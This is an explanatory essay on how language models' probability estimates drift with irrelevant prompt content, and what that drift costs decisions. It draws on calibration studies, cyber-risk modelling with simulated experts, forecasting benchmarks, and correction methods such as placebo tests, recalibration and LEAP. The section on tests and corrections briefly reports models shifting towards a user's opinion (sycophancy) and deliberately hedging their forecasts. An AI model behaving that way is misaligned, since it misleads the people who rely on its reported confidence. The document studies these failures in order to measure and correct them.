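Another way to interpret a model's words is to check how often it is right when it uses them. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models answer questions with expressions of confidence. They then calculated, for each expression, the value that best predicted whether the answer was correct.

When GPT-4o called its answer to a science question "almost certain", it was right 68% of the time, whereas people use the phrase to mean 92%. Its "very likely" answers were right only 36% of the time, compared with 85% in human usage, and its "I think" answers were right more often than either, at 71%. The figure for "likely" was 0%, probably because GPT-4o rarely used the word and happened to be wrong when it did. GPT-4o is an old model, and these figures describe confidence in answers rather than in forecasts. Still, someone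 who read its "very likely" as 85% would have trusted those answers far too much.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) choose an uncertainty phrase for each level of a model's confidence based on how people interpret such phrases on average, so that the reader's usual interpretation will be about right.

### When the model disagrees with the speaker

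A model's reading of a probability word may also depend on whether the model agrees with the person who used it. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) gave 94 people and ten models statements such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets". They asked how probable the statement was from Maria's point of view. Neither the people nor the models could check how many pets the boss had, so their answers depended almost entirely on the word "likely". Seven of the ten models matched typical human readings better than individual people did.

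The researchers then used facts that the models probably knew, such as the capital of Peru, and made half of the statements false. Although the question was still what the speaker believed, the six best models gave answers 7 points higher on average when the statement was true. For the word "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. With another 400 statements from school science, the gap was between 6 and 17 points for nine of the ten models. People's answers depended much less on whether the statement was true.

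A small gap might be justified, since someone who knows geography is likely to be more confident about a true statement than a false one. But the speakers were identified only by name, and they had already said how confident they were.

The model's own opinion can also cause drift. The remark about coffee changes the model's estimate of an event, while the opinion changes its estimate of what someone else thinks, even though that person's words are the same. The opinion would be relevant if the question were whether the statement is true, but it is almost no evidence of what Maria meant by "likely".

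The error matters when a model combines its own estimate with someone else's. Suppose the model gives a merger a 30% chance, and an analyst calls the merger "likely", meaning 70%. Weighting the two equally should give 50%. If the model interprets "likely" as 60% because its own estimate is lower, the result is 45%, which counts the model's estimate twice. An irrelevant remark that lowered the model's estimate could then also lower its interpretation of "likely", although Belem and colleagues did not test this.

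The same thing can happen when a model summarises a text. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines for two passages with the same structure, each reporting that scientists thought a claim was "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but mentioned only a "possible link" between early vaccination and a higher risk of autism. A reader could not tell from the headlines that the scientists had expressed the same confidence in both claims, though the weaker headline may do less harm because the vaccination claim is false.

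### Who is asking

The way someone asks a question can also change the probability a chatbot assigns to a word. In March 2025, Jackson and colleagues tested four chatbots with questions they had written from imaginary patients about ten words for medical risk. In response to calm questions about mild conditions, Grok 2.0 gave "possible" a probability of 14%, and Gemini 2.0 gave it 56%.

The researchers then added anxious language or made the condition more serious. These changes significantly changed the number in 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. A patient's anxiety is no evidence of what a doctor meant by "rare", so a change caused by anxious language is drift. The effect of seriousness is harder to judge, because people may respond to it in the same way. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people took the same word to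 mean a higher probability when the outcome was more severe.

When the instructions did not require a number, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave patients no number in 31% of cases overall and in 43% of cases with anxious language. ChatGPT-4o gave none in more than 90% of cases overall.

Ulmer and colleagues tested how social setting affects the way models express their own confidence. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in nine settings. The model played, for example, an employee who wanted to impress the boss, a suspect under interrogation, a parent talking to a child or a citizen in an audience with a monarch. The models could express their confidence as a percentage, in words or not at all.

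In the neutral setting, most models either expressed no confidence or expressed it with only a word or only a number. When talking to a monarch, they almost always expressed confidence, often with both. In some cases, models used confident phrases only for correct answers and hedges only for wrong ones, while in others the pattern tended to be the reverse. Across this experiment and a similar one with questions from different academic subjects, the calibration error of the percentages reached 44 points.

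The social setting has no bearing on the right answer to a trivia question, but the results are an imperfect measure of drift because the setting may have changed the models' answers as well as their confidence in them. The models were also playing a part, and an employee who wants to impress the boss might well sound more certain. The results are most relevant to products that give a model a character, since that character can affect how sure the model sounds.

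Models probably also use words like "likely" partly because they are common in written text. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of confidence in news articles, scientific papers, books and online comments, and found that those common in these texts also tended to be common in the models' answers.

### An illustration: 10% becomes 20%

Suppose a model gives a 10% chance to a loss of $50,000, so the expected loss is $5,000, and it reports that the loss is "unlikely". The survey median for "unlikely" is 20%, so a reader who uses that number will calculate an expected loss of $10,000, twice the amount implied by the model's own forecast.

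A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% will expect to lose $2,500, and one who takes it to mean 35% will expect to lose $17,500. Petridis and colleagues warn that readers can also underestimate the risk. If the model uses "unlikely" for a 25% risk, the expected loss is $12,500, and the typical reader will underestimate it by a fifth.

Words can also hide drift or magnify it. Suppose the model writes "unlikely" for probabilities from 10% to 35% and "about even" for those just above. An irrelevant remark that moves its forecast from 15% to 25% won't change the word, so the reader won't notice the shift. One that moves it from 34% to 36% will change the word, and the typical reader's estimate will jump from 20% to 50%.

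## What a drifting probability does to a decision

How much drift costs depends on what someone does with the number. In the simplest case, a person can pay a fixed cost C to avoid a possible loss L. Not paying costs qL on average, where q is the true probability of the loss, so paying is cheaper when q is greater than C/L. Someone who has only a model's stated probability p will apply the same rule to that:

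pay if p > C/L.

With C = 10 and L = 100, the threshold for paying is 10%. If the true probability is 8%, not paying is the better choice, with an expected cost of 8. If the model's estimate drifts to 9%, neither the decision nor its expected cost changes. If it drifts to 12%, the person pays 10, which is 2 more than the expected cost of not paying.

| True probability | Stated probability | Decision | Better decision | Extra expected cost |
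|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 9% | Don't pay | Don't pay | 0 |
| 8% | 12% | Pay | Don't pay | 2 |
| 8% | 40% | Pay | Don't pay | 2 |
| 12% | 8% | Don't pay | Pay | 2 |
| 30% | 9% | Don't pay | Pay | 20 |
| 50% | 70% | Pay | Pay | 0 |

When the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the extra expected cost is L × |q - C/L|. This doesn't depend on the size of the drift, so answers of 12% and 40% are equally costly when the true probability is 8%. A small drift changes the decision only near the threshold, where the two choices have similar expected costs. If the model's original answer was correct, a drift of four percentage points adds at most 4 to the expected cost in this example. A large drift can add more, especially if it is downwards, because a missed loss can cost up to 90 more than protection would have, while unnecessary protection wastes at most 10.

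This also explains why the Brier score can make drift look harmless. If many people act on the same stated probability and their thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, their average extra loss is L(p - q)^2/2, which is proportional to the Brier penalty. When 8% is stated as 12%, that average is only 0.08 per person, but the entire loss falls on the 4% of people whose thresholds are between 8% and 12%.

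The rule assumes that paying prevents the entire loss. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles to 20%. Someone who could not survive a loss of 100 should pay at a lower probability than the rule implies. Some decisions have no threshold. An insurer setting a premium or a bank setting aside money for bad loans uses the probability itself, so every point of drift changes the amount.

### Rare events and chains of steps

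Suppose a loss of $1,000,000 has a true probability of 0.1% and a model states 1%. The drift is less than one percentage point, but it raises the expected loss from $1,000 to $10,000. A $5,000 safeguard that removes the risk then appears worth buying, although it costs $4,000 more than the expected loss it prevents. The error adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score, so an accuracy test would almost certainly miss it. A model that answers in whole percentages can't state 0.1%. It has to choose between 1% and 0%, and at 0% no safeguard would appear worth buying.

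Small errors also grow when someone multiplies several probabilities. If an attack needs five steps to succeed and each has a probability of 0.3 once the earlier steps have succeeded, the probability of the whole attack is 0.3^5 = 0.0024. If a stray sentence in the prompt template raises each estimate from 0.3 to 0.4, the product is 0.4^5 = 0.0102, more than four times as high. In general, an error that multiplies each of n probabilities by r multiplies their product by r^n.

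Errors that differ from step to step distort the product less on average. If each answer were equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, independently of the others, the average product would still be 0.0024. But a single product could range from 0.0003 to 0.0102, with a standard deviation of 0.0020, so an analyst who calculates it only once could still get a result far from the average.

The probability of each step also has to be conditional on the steps before it, since the chance of stealing data depends on having got into the network. AI systems may be weak at estimating conditional probabilities. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but had no new measurement as of November 2026.

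### Drift across many decisions

An organisation that makes many decisions has to distinguish random drift from shared drift. Suppose it handles 1,000 cases with the costs above, half with a true probability of 8% and half with 12%. If it protects none of them, the expected total loss is 10,000. The table compares random drift, where each stated probability moves four percentage points up or down at random, with shared drift, where they all move four points in the same direction.

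| Drift | Estimated total loss | Unnecessary protection | Missing protection | Extra expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0 cases | 0 cases | 0 |
| Random, up or down | About 10,000 | About 250 | About 250 | About 1,000 |
| Up in every case | 14,000 | 500 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Down in every case | 6,000 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 |

Random drift nearly cancels out in the total, where its standard deviation is only about 126, so a manager who checks the total will see nothing wrong even though half of the cases get the wrong treatment. Shared drift makes the total wrong by 40%, which is serious for anyone setting a budget or reserve. But once the organisation knows that every answer is four points too high, it can correct every decision by raising its threshold from 10% to 14%, while no single threshold can correct for random drift.

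Repeating a question also doesn't remove an error that all the answers share. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict the probability that a learner would get each step of a problem right. Its predictions in different runs agreed well, with correlations of about 0.77, but were 33 percentage points too high on average. With more context in the prompt, they were 47 points too high. The added context was somewhat informative, since the correlation between predictions and results rose from 0.03 to 0.10. But a teacher who used these predictions to decide who needed help would have overlooked many struggling learners, and the agreement between runs would have been falsely reassuring.

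### Simulated experts in a cyber-risk model

The research organisation SaferAI has built one of the best-documented systems for using model-generated probabilities. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiplied the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They calculated the probability of success by multiplying one factor for each necessary step of the attack.

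Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied most of the thousands of estimates because human experts would have taken too long. It answered in the role of five invented cybersecurity specialists. Each prompt gave the value without AI assistance and described the hardest benchmark task that a hypothetical AI could solve. The model estimated how much an attacker with that AI would gain.

Murray and colleagues checked the method by having nine human experts make the same estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, and by having one expert review all the model's values for implausible figures. Under the procedure in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the human experts do calibration exercises and discuss their reasons with experienced forecasters before revising their answers. The simulated experts had no such help, and they gave only one round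 of estimates because a second round had made little difference in early tests.

The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied, so two factors that are each 70% too low give a result that is only 9% of the correct value. The human experts' figures sometimes implied an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the model's figures did.

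Strangely, the chained estimates for espionage also implied that current AI would make attackers less dangerous. The model's stated reason was that AI tools would create friction for skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues explain that small decreases in several factors combined into a large one, and that the model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original data supported, which lowered the averages further. In some cases the model also estimated a smaller gain for attackers from an AI that could solve a harder task. That should not happen, because under the prompt's assumptions the AI could solve all the easier tasks too.

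The intended users include security teams choosing defences, AI companies deciding whether to release a model, and governments setting limits on risk. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. This seems right given the gaps in the quantities, although the close match on probabilities is encouraging.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested a similar method on questions with known answers. (Fritz also worked on the SaferAI report.) They hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked five simulated experts to estimate it from the other agents' results. On three benchmarks, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, whereas using the other agents' mean as the estimate gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. Estimating these rates is easier than estimating the success of a real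 attack, because the prompt contains closely related results. Even so, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

The simulated experts were also much less independent than five people would be. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's ransomware questions, different personas on one model gave first answers that differed by 2.4 points, which fell to 0.5 points after they were shown a summary of each other's views. The same persona on two different models still differed by 4.4 points after this step. An organisation that counts five agreeing personas as five independent opinions will therefore underestimate its uncertainty. Comparing different models is a better guide to that uncertainty, although they can share errors too.

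One error affected both models. The information sheet said that 30% of ransomware victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. When asked how large a payment would be, four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000, the product of the two figures. Their answers came close to the human estimates again when Lorenz and Fritz specified that the question was about victims who pay. Without the human estimates for comparison, the agreement between personas could easily have been mistaken for a sound consensus.

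### Bets, trades and advice

Other organisations already act on such numbers. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the company FutureSearch bets its own money on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's probability differs from the market price. Its portfolio, initially $100,000, gained 6% between June and September 2026.

A bet follows the cost-loss rule, with the market price as the threshold. But betting only when the model's probability differs from the price tends to select the cases in which the model has drifted. Suppose the market price of 40% is correct, and irrelevant text moves the model's answer to 36% or 44%. A company that trades on every four-point gap will trade every time and, before fees, earn nothing on average.

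Profits are a direct check on this, but a few months of returns from one portfolio aren't enough to separate skill from luck. According to the same article, a developer at another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it's a poor guide to what a typical user can expect. Forecasting companies can also rerun their systems on past questions, using only data from before the event, to see how a change in the instructions would have altered the forecast. That helps to detect drift, provided the outcome wasn't in the model's training data.

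Mantic, a British start-up, sells forecasts. Its co-founder Toby Shevlane said in The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* that some customers use them in trading decisions. The company also forecasts regulatory developments for a large American firm and has worked for the British government. As an outside check on its accuracy, Metaculus ranked its bot fourth of 173 in a spring 2026 tournament. But the tournament's questions resolved within months, and a customer planning for new regulation may need to look years ahead.

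### How people read a model's confidence

A person who makes the final decision could correct for drift, but only if they notice when the model is unreliable. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well 301 people could judge this. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, without seeing the model's token probabilities, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. With the models' ordinary explanations, people overestimated the accuracy of the answers, and their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did.

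Longer explanations made people more confident, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Length was therefore an uninformative input to the reader. Even if an irrelevant remark leaves a model's stated probability unchanged, a longer explanation around that probability could still change what someone decides.

The overestimate may be larger than in ordinary use because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover a wide range of model confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People who were used to better answers had no way to know this. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are also old. A more useful result for designers is that people were better at judging the answers when the wording of the explanation matched the model's token probabilities. This helps only if those probabilities are sound, and readers differ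 widely in how they interpret words such as "likely".

Showing uncertainty in more detail does not always help users. In the experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking the uncertainty of individual words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find its errors. Marking the uncertainty of the relations between pieces of information made people less confident in their final answers, but they also clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking. A drifting probability could be especially harmful in such a display, because the users most likely to notice the drift would be those who still checked other sources.

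### When the model makes the decision

If a model also acts, its stated probability may not determine what it does. The models that Pal and colleagues tested bet in line with their own probabilities at most 79% of the time. The researchers also compared this consistency with calibration across seven models, and found rank correlations from -0.46 to 0.25, depending on how they measured belief and what the model had to maximise. These correlations come from too few models to establish a relationship, but they give no support to the assumption that a model with well-calibrated probabilities will also bet in line with them.

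The models seem to have bet according to some stable rule that their stated probabilities did not capture. When the researchers changed the goal of the betting task, the correlation between a model's betting directions under the two goals was still about 85% to 90%. Invented market panels also made some models much more willing to forecast while their stated probabilities stayed fairly close to 50%, so an organisation that tests only the probabilities can miss a change in what a model does.

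Pal and colleagues also gave the models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. For six of the seven models, the second answer predicted the diagnosis less well than the first. The researchers used the token probabilities of one-letter answers because the models often refused to write a number. Those probabilities tend to be too extreme in instruction-tuned models, so the result may not apply to probabilities that models write down. Still, a clinic that tested a model only on complete records would not learn how it behaves when results arrive one at a time.

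A model can also state a probability that doesn't match its own written analysis. *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026) describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million primary votes by a historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio unstable and gave a probability of 25%, but more than two million people voted.

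Schwarz thinks the agent backed away from a correct conclusion. The case is less clear to me, because 1.34 million is only 3% above the threshold and an unstable ratio justifies some doubt. An answer near 50% would have been reasonable, but the analysis gives little reason to go as low as 25%. The example comes from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so we can't tell from it how common the problem is. It still gives a decision-maker a reason to read the calculation as well as the probability it produced.

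### The available alternative

The case for relying on models is much stronger than it was in 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by 20 points.

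The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* similarly found in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from individuals working largely alone, although teams usually do better. It also notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt. A forecast that copies the market may be accurate, but it is of little use to someone who can look up the price. The Metaculus result is less open to these objections, because the human forecasts were current and hidden from the bots.

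Both results describe the best systems, many of which combine several models and search for information in stages, so they are a poor guide to what a chatbot will produce when asked a single question. In the spring tournament, Metaculus also ran individual models with one standard prompt and a summary of the news, and only one of them finished in the top 20. In summer, combining all 274 bots gave a score 12 points below the professionals', so adding weaker forecasts made the result worse.

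Human estimates have similar faults. In an earlier cybersecurity study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two panels of experts differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points on the same questions, while GPT-5.1 was within 5.0 points of one panel. In SaferAI's study, one expert gave a figure that was a third of the starting value, apparently without considering that value. Uninformative personality sketches also moved people away from the correct base rate. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, concedes that AI agents sometimes misapply probability and are overconfident, but adds that human forecasters do the same.

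Humans and models can also make the same mistake. Astral Codex Ten reports that leading human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it did so within months. Asking a human to confirm a model's number does little to catch a mistake they share.

An estimate from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, whereas FutureSearch takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars. For most everyday decisions, the realistic alternative to a model is therefore a base rate, a rule of thumb or no estimate.

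Suppose an organisation has 1,000 cases, again with C = 10 and L = 100. The true probability is 2% in 800 of them and 30% in the other 200. If the organisation knows only the average, 7.6%, it will protect none of them and expect to lose 7,600. If it knew the true probability for each case, it would protect the 200 high-risk cases for 2,000 and expect to lose 1,600 on the rest, for an expected total of 3,600.

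If a model's answers are all four points too high, it gives 6% and 34%, but every decision is still correct and the total stays at 3,600. If random drift instead pushes a tenth of the low-risk cases above the threshold, the organisation protects 80 cases unnecessarily and the total rises to 4,240, which is still far better than having no model. But if every answer is ten points too high, the low-risk cases appear to have a 12% risk. The organisation then protects all 1,000 cases, which brings the total to 10,000, and would have done better using the average instead of the model.

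## Testing and correcting a model's risk figure

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can measure its drift on the questions they care about, even without access to token probabilities.

### A placebo test

1. Choose questions like those the model will face in use. Fix the wording of each event, the facts in the prompt, the elicitation format and the version of the model.
2. Ask each question at least ten times with nothing added, in a new session each time, and average the answers. Then do the same again. The difference between the two averages shows the ordinary variation.
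3. Write several uninformative inputs of different kinds, such as a passing remark, a remark that contains a number, an unrelated paragraph and a second copy of a fact already in the prompt.
4. Add one input at a time, always in the same place, and ask each question as often as before.
5. Calculate the average signed and absolute shifts for each input and compare them with the ordinary variation.
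6. Count how many decisions change.

In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a company asks a model for the probability that each of four suppliers will miss a delivery. The company arranges a backup if the probability is above 10%. Each probability is the average of ten answers.

| Supplier | Nothing added | Nothing added, repeated | Coffee remark | Phone battery at 70% | Paragraph about a library |
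|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 5% | 4% | 7% | 8% |
| B | 8% | 7% | 9% | 12% | 5% |
| C | 12% | 12% | 11% | 15% | 8% |
| D | 30% | 31% | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Average signed shift | | +0.25 | 0 | +3.5 | +0.5 |
| Average absolute shift | | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Decisions changed | | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The coffee remark changed the answers no more than repeating the question did. The battery remark raised every answer by three or four percentage points, enough that the company would now pay for a backup for supplier B. The library paragraph caused the largest absolute shift and would leave supplier C without a backup, even though its signed average shift was small. A real test would need dozens of questions, because with only four, a single odd answer can change the result.

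A company that will ask the model only once should also count how many individual answers fall on each side of the threshold, which an average doesn't show. If three of the ten original answers about supplier B were above 10%, the company's decision would partly depend on luck even without any added text.

Some inputs, such as a user's opinion, are not clean placebos because they might be evidence. To address this in *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) attributed the same opinion either to the user or to a named stranger. They asked models how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or socially acceptable. Nothing in the prompt suggested that the user knew more than the stranger, so a larger shift towards the opinion when it was the user's is hard to justify as a response to evidence.

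The extra shift was 0.07 in log-odds for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.16 for the very small Llama 3.2 1B. These shifts would move a probability of 50% to 52% and 76%, respectively. GPT-4o mini moved by 0.32 towards the stranger's opinion and only another 0.08 when the opinion was the user's. Someone who compared only its answers with and without the user's opinion would have attributed the whole shift of 0.40 to sycophancy.

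### What a passing model can still get wrong

A model that always answers 30% passes the placebo test. It would fail a coherence check, because four mutually exclusive outcomes at 30% each add up to 120%. But a model that always gave each of the four outcomes 25% would pass both tests, and its flaw would show only if it were given informative evidence or its estimates were compared with actual outcomes. The placebo test should therefore include a few informative inputs, such as news of a fire at a supplier's factory.

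Coherence checks work best on questions with close logical links. Andrews and Sarkar compared question sets of the same size, some of which included all the joint events that add up to a simpler event. For example, the probability of a large loss today should equal the sum of its joint probabilities with each possible return tomorrow. The guaranteed profit from betting against GPT-OSS-120B was 0.0021 higher with these linked questions than with more scattered questions about the same two days, an increase as large as the model's average profit in the basic test.

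Scoring forecasts against outcomes is a less sensitive way to compare models than checking their coherence. In the same study, 101 of the 105 possible pairs of models differed clearly in coherence, but only 32 differed clearly in Brier score. A user with few resolved cases can therefore learn more about a model's consistency than about its accuracy.

This is especially a problem with rare events. Suppose a model gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events, and three of them happen. The record matches the forecasts exactly, but the 95% interval for the true rate still runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Pooling similar events helps, as does scoring the model on more common events that lead to the rare one. A bank with no record of successful thefts may have many attempted break-ins on which to score the model, although accurate forecasts of attempts are only weak evidence that the model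 can estimate the chance that one succeeds.

Users can still check a model's estimates for coherence when they have no outcome data. A loss above $1 million can't be more likely than one above $100,000, and a first failure within a year can't be more likely than one within ten years. The placebo test also works, provided the user measures drift in log-odds and the answer format allows small enough values, such as a number of cases in 100,000.

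### Recalibrating on the log-odds scale

With enough resolved cases, a user can correct the model's answers as well as test them. A common correction, called Platt scaling, is

logit(p') = a + b logit(p),

where logit means the log-odds, p is the stated probability and p' is the corrected one. The value of a moves all the forecasts in one direction, so a = -0.69 halves the odds. A value of b above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a value below 1 pulls them towards it. The user chooses the a and b that give the best score on past cases, then checks them on cases left out of the fitting.

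Suppose the company's original answers were right, but every future prompt will contain the battery remark. Then a = 0 and b = 1.21 would nearly undo the drift. Supplier B's 12% has a logit of -1.99, and multiplying that by 1.21 gives -2.41, or 8.2%. The four answers become about 4%, 8%, 11% and 31%, and all four decisions are right again.

No values of a and b can do this for the library paragraph. With that paragraph in the prompt, the model answered 8% for both supplier A and supplier C, although without it the answers were 4% for A and 12% for C. A formula that receives only the 8% has to return the same number for both. The battery remark would cause the same problem if it appeared in only some prompts, because an answer of 12% could then mean supplier B with the remark or supplier C without it. Someone who knew which prompts contained the remark could fit a separate correction for them,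 but deleting the remark would be easier.

A correction should also cover related answers. Suppose a model's estimate rises from 20% to 40% after it reads some news, and past cases show that the 20% should have been 10%. Correcting only the first answer would greatly exaggerate the effect of the news, because the estimate would then rise from 10% to 40%. Atwell and colleagues multiply the odds of both answers by the same factor, which turns the 40% into about 23% and preserves the effect of the news on the odds. In their experiments, correcting only the initial answers made the models' updates less consistent with Bayes' rule, while correcting both made them more consistent.

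### Two kinds of excessive caution

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. Several agents search for news and make separate forecasts, a supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and log-odds scaling then corrects the result. The researchers report that language models hedge towards 50%. In one example, a model calculated that a swimming record had about a 0.13% chance of being broken in any week, which implies a chance above 99% that it would last the month in question. The model answered 97%, explicitly as a hedge. The other printed example is weaker evidence of hedging, because the model gave a bond index a 60% chance of rising, and the index had historically risen in about 61% of months.

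They set a to 0 and b to √3, or about 1.73, a value proposed in earlier theoretical work. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182, and averaging ten forecasts improved it to 0.1140. The correction improved the average's score further, to 0.1076. When they instead fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, a little over half the improvement. Averaging can remove more random error here than in GPT-OSS-120B's nearly identical answers about shares, because the agents' searches can take different paths.

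With b = √3, the same correction lowers a stated risk of 10% to 2.2%. If 10% was right, the corrected figure understates the expected loss by more than three quarters but adds only 0.006 to the expected Brier score. A good average score on ordinary questions is therefore weak support for using the correction on rare, costly events.

As Alur and colleagues point out, the correction also worsens any forecast that starts on the wrong side of 50%. It would have worsened all four forecasts in Schwarz's account of underconfidence. The agent gave 25% to high turnout in New York, 8% to a United Nations ceasefire resolution and 10% to confirmed direct contact between the United States and Venezuela. All three happened, and scaling by √3 would have lowered the forecasts to 13%, 1.4% and 2.2%. The fourth was an 85% forecast that the Argentine peso would lose at least 8% of its value. It lost about 5%,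 so this looks more like overconfidence.

By "underconfidence", Schwarz means failing to follow an argument to its conclusion, which is different from staying too close to 50%. A formula that uses only the final number can't correct this failure. The account also comes from Schwarz's company, FutureSearch, which was describing its own agent on its own benchmark.

### Judging each piece of evidence separately

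Instead of correcting the final number, a forecasting system can limit what each piece of text is able to change. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, do this by never asking the model for a forecast based on all the evidence. The method has three main steps:

1. It sets a prior, the probability before anyone looks at the evidence. This comes from past data if a reliable series exists, and otherwise from the model's background knowledge or a neutral default.
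2. It shows the model the question and one piece of evidence, and asks how strongly that piece supports or opposes each possible answer. The model can't see the other evidence or a running forecast.
3. It combines the judgements with the prior using a fixed formula.

When several answers can be true at once, LEAP treats each one as a separate yes-or-no event. The formula is then Bayes' rule in log-odds:

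logit(p) = logit(prior) + Σ w_i ln(t_i / f_i).

Here t_i is the probability of seeing item i if the event happens, f_i is the probability of seeing it if the event does not happen, and w_i is a weight that depends on the type of evidence. Strong support means t = 0.85 and f = 0.15. With a weight of 1, this multiplies the odds by 5.7, which raises a prior of 10% to 39%.

If the model rates the next item as irrelevant, t and f are both about 0.5, so the logarithm of their ratio is about 0 and the forecast stays at about 39%. The item can't affect how the model assesses the other evidence, because it appears in a separate call. A remark about coffee would thus have no effect as long as the system passed it on as a separate item and the model rated it as irrelevant. If the remark were part of the question itself, it would appear in every call.

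The judgements still come from the model, and small errors in them add up. If the model gave six irrelevant items t = 0.55 and f = 0.45 instead of 0.5 each, a prior of 10% would rise to 27%. LEAP can query the model about each item several times and reduce that item's influence if the answers disagree, but this doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Repeated news can also distort the forecast. The model identifies the source behind each item, and LEAP keeps only one item per source. If the model missed a copy of the strongly supportive item, the copy would also be counted and the forecast would rise from 39% to 78%.

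A model forecasting the next daily high of Apple's share price treated an analyst's $190 price target as an estimate of that high, although recent highs were around $250. LEAP discarded the $190 figure because it was more than four standard deviations from the prior. This check applies only to numerical forecasts with a prior based on past data.

Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt containing all the same evidence. LEAP raised accuracy by 1.7 to 8.2 percentage points across five models. The Brier score improved clearly for three models, was almost unchanged for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and got slightly worse for DeepSeek-V3.2. Only 157 of the 347 tasks were forecasts, and the rest were research questions with known answers.

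They examined the reasons for the improvement on 60 tasks with GPT-5.4-mini:

| Method | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt with all the evidence | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| The same with LEAP's prior, average of two answers | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| LEAP without its prior | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without grouping by source | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| Full LEAP | 0.206 | 0.088 |

The two-answer version used about as much text as LEAP, so neither the prior nor the extra computation explains the whole improvement. Without a prior, LEAP scored worse than the single prompt, so its users still need a sound base rate.

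These experiments measured accuracy with real search results and did not measure drift. But LEAP makes drift easy to trace, because a user can remove one item and recalculate the forecast without calling the model again. If removing the coffee remark changes the forecast, the model wrongly treated the remark as evidence.

### Telling the model to avoid bias

Adding an instruction to a prompt takes much less work than building a new forecasting system. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions or changes to a plain forecasting prompt on 100 questions, using four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows the estimated change in the Brier score for some of these prompt changes, where a negative number is an improvement. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23.

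| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Think about how often the event happens in similar cases | -0.014 |
| Start from the base rate | -0.011 |
| Reason step by step | -0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Avoid anchoring | +0.001 |
| Avoid a bias towards round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |
| Propose, evaluate and select an answer | +0.033 |

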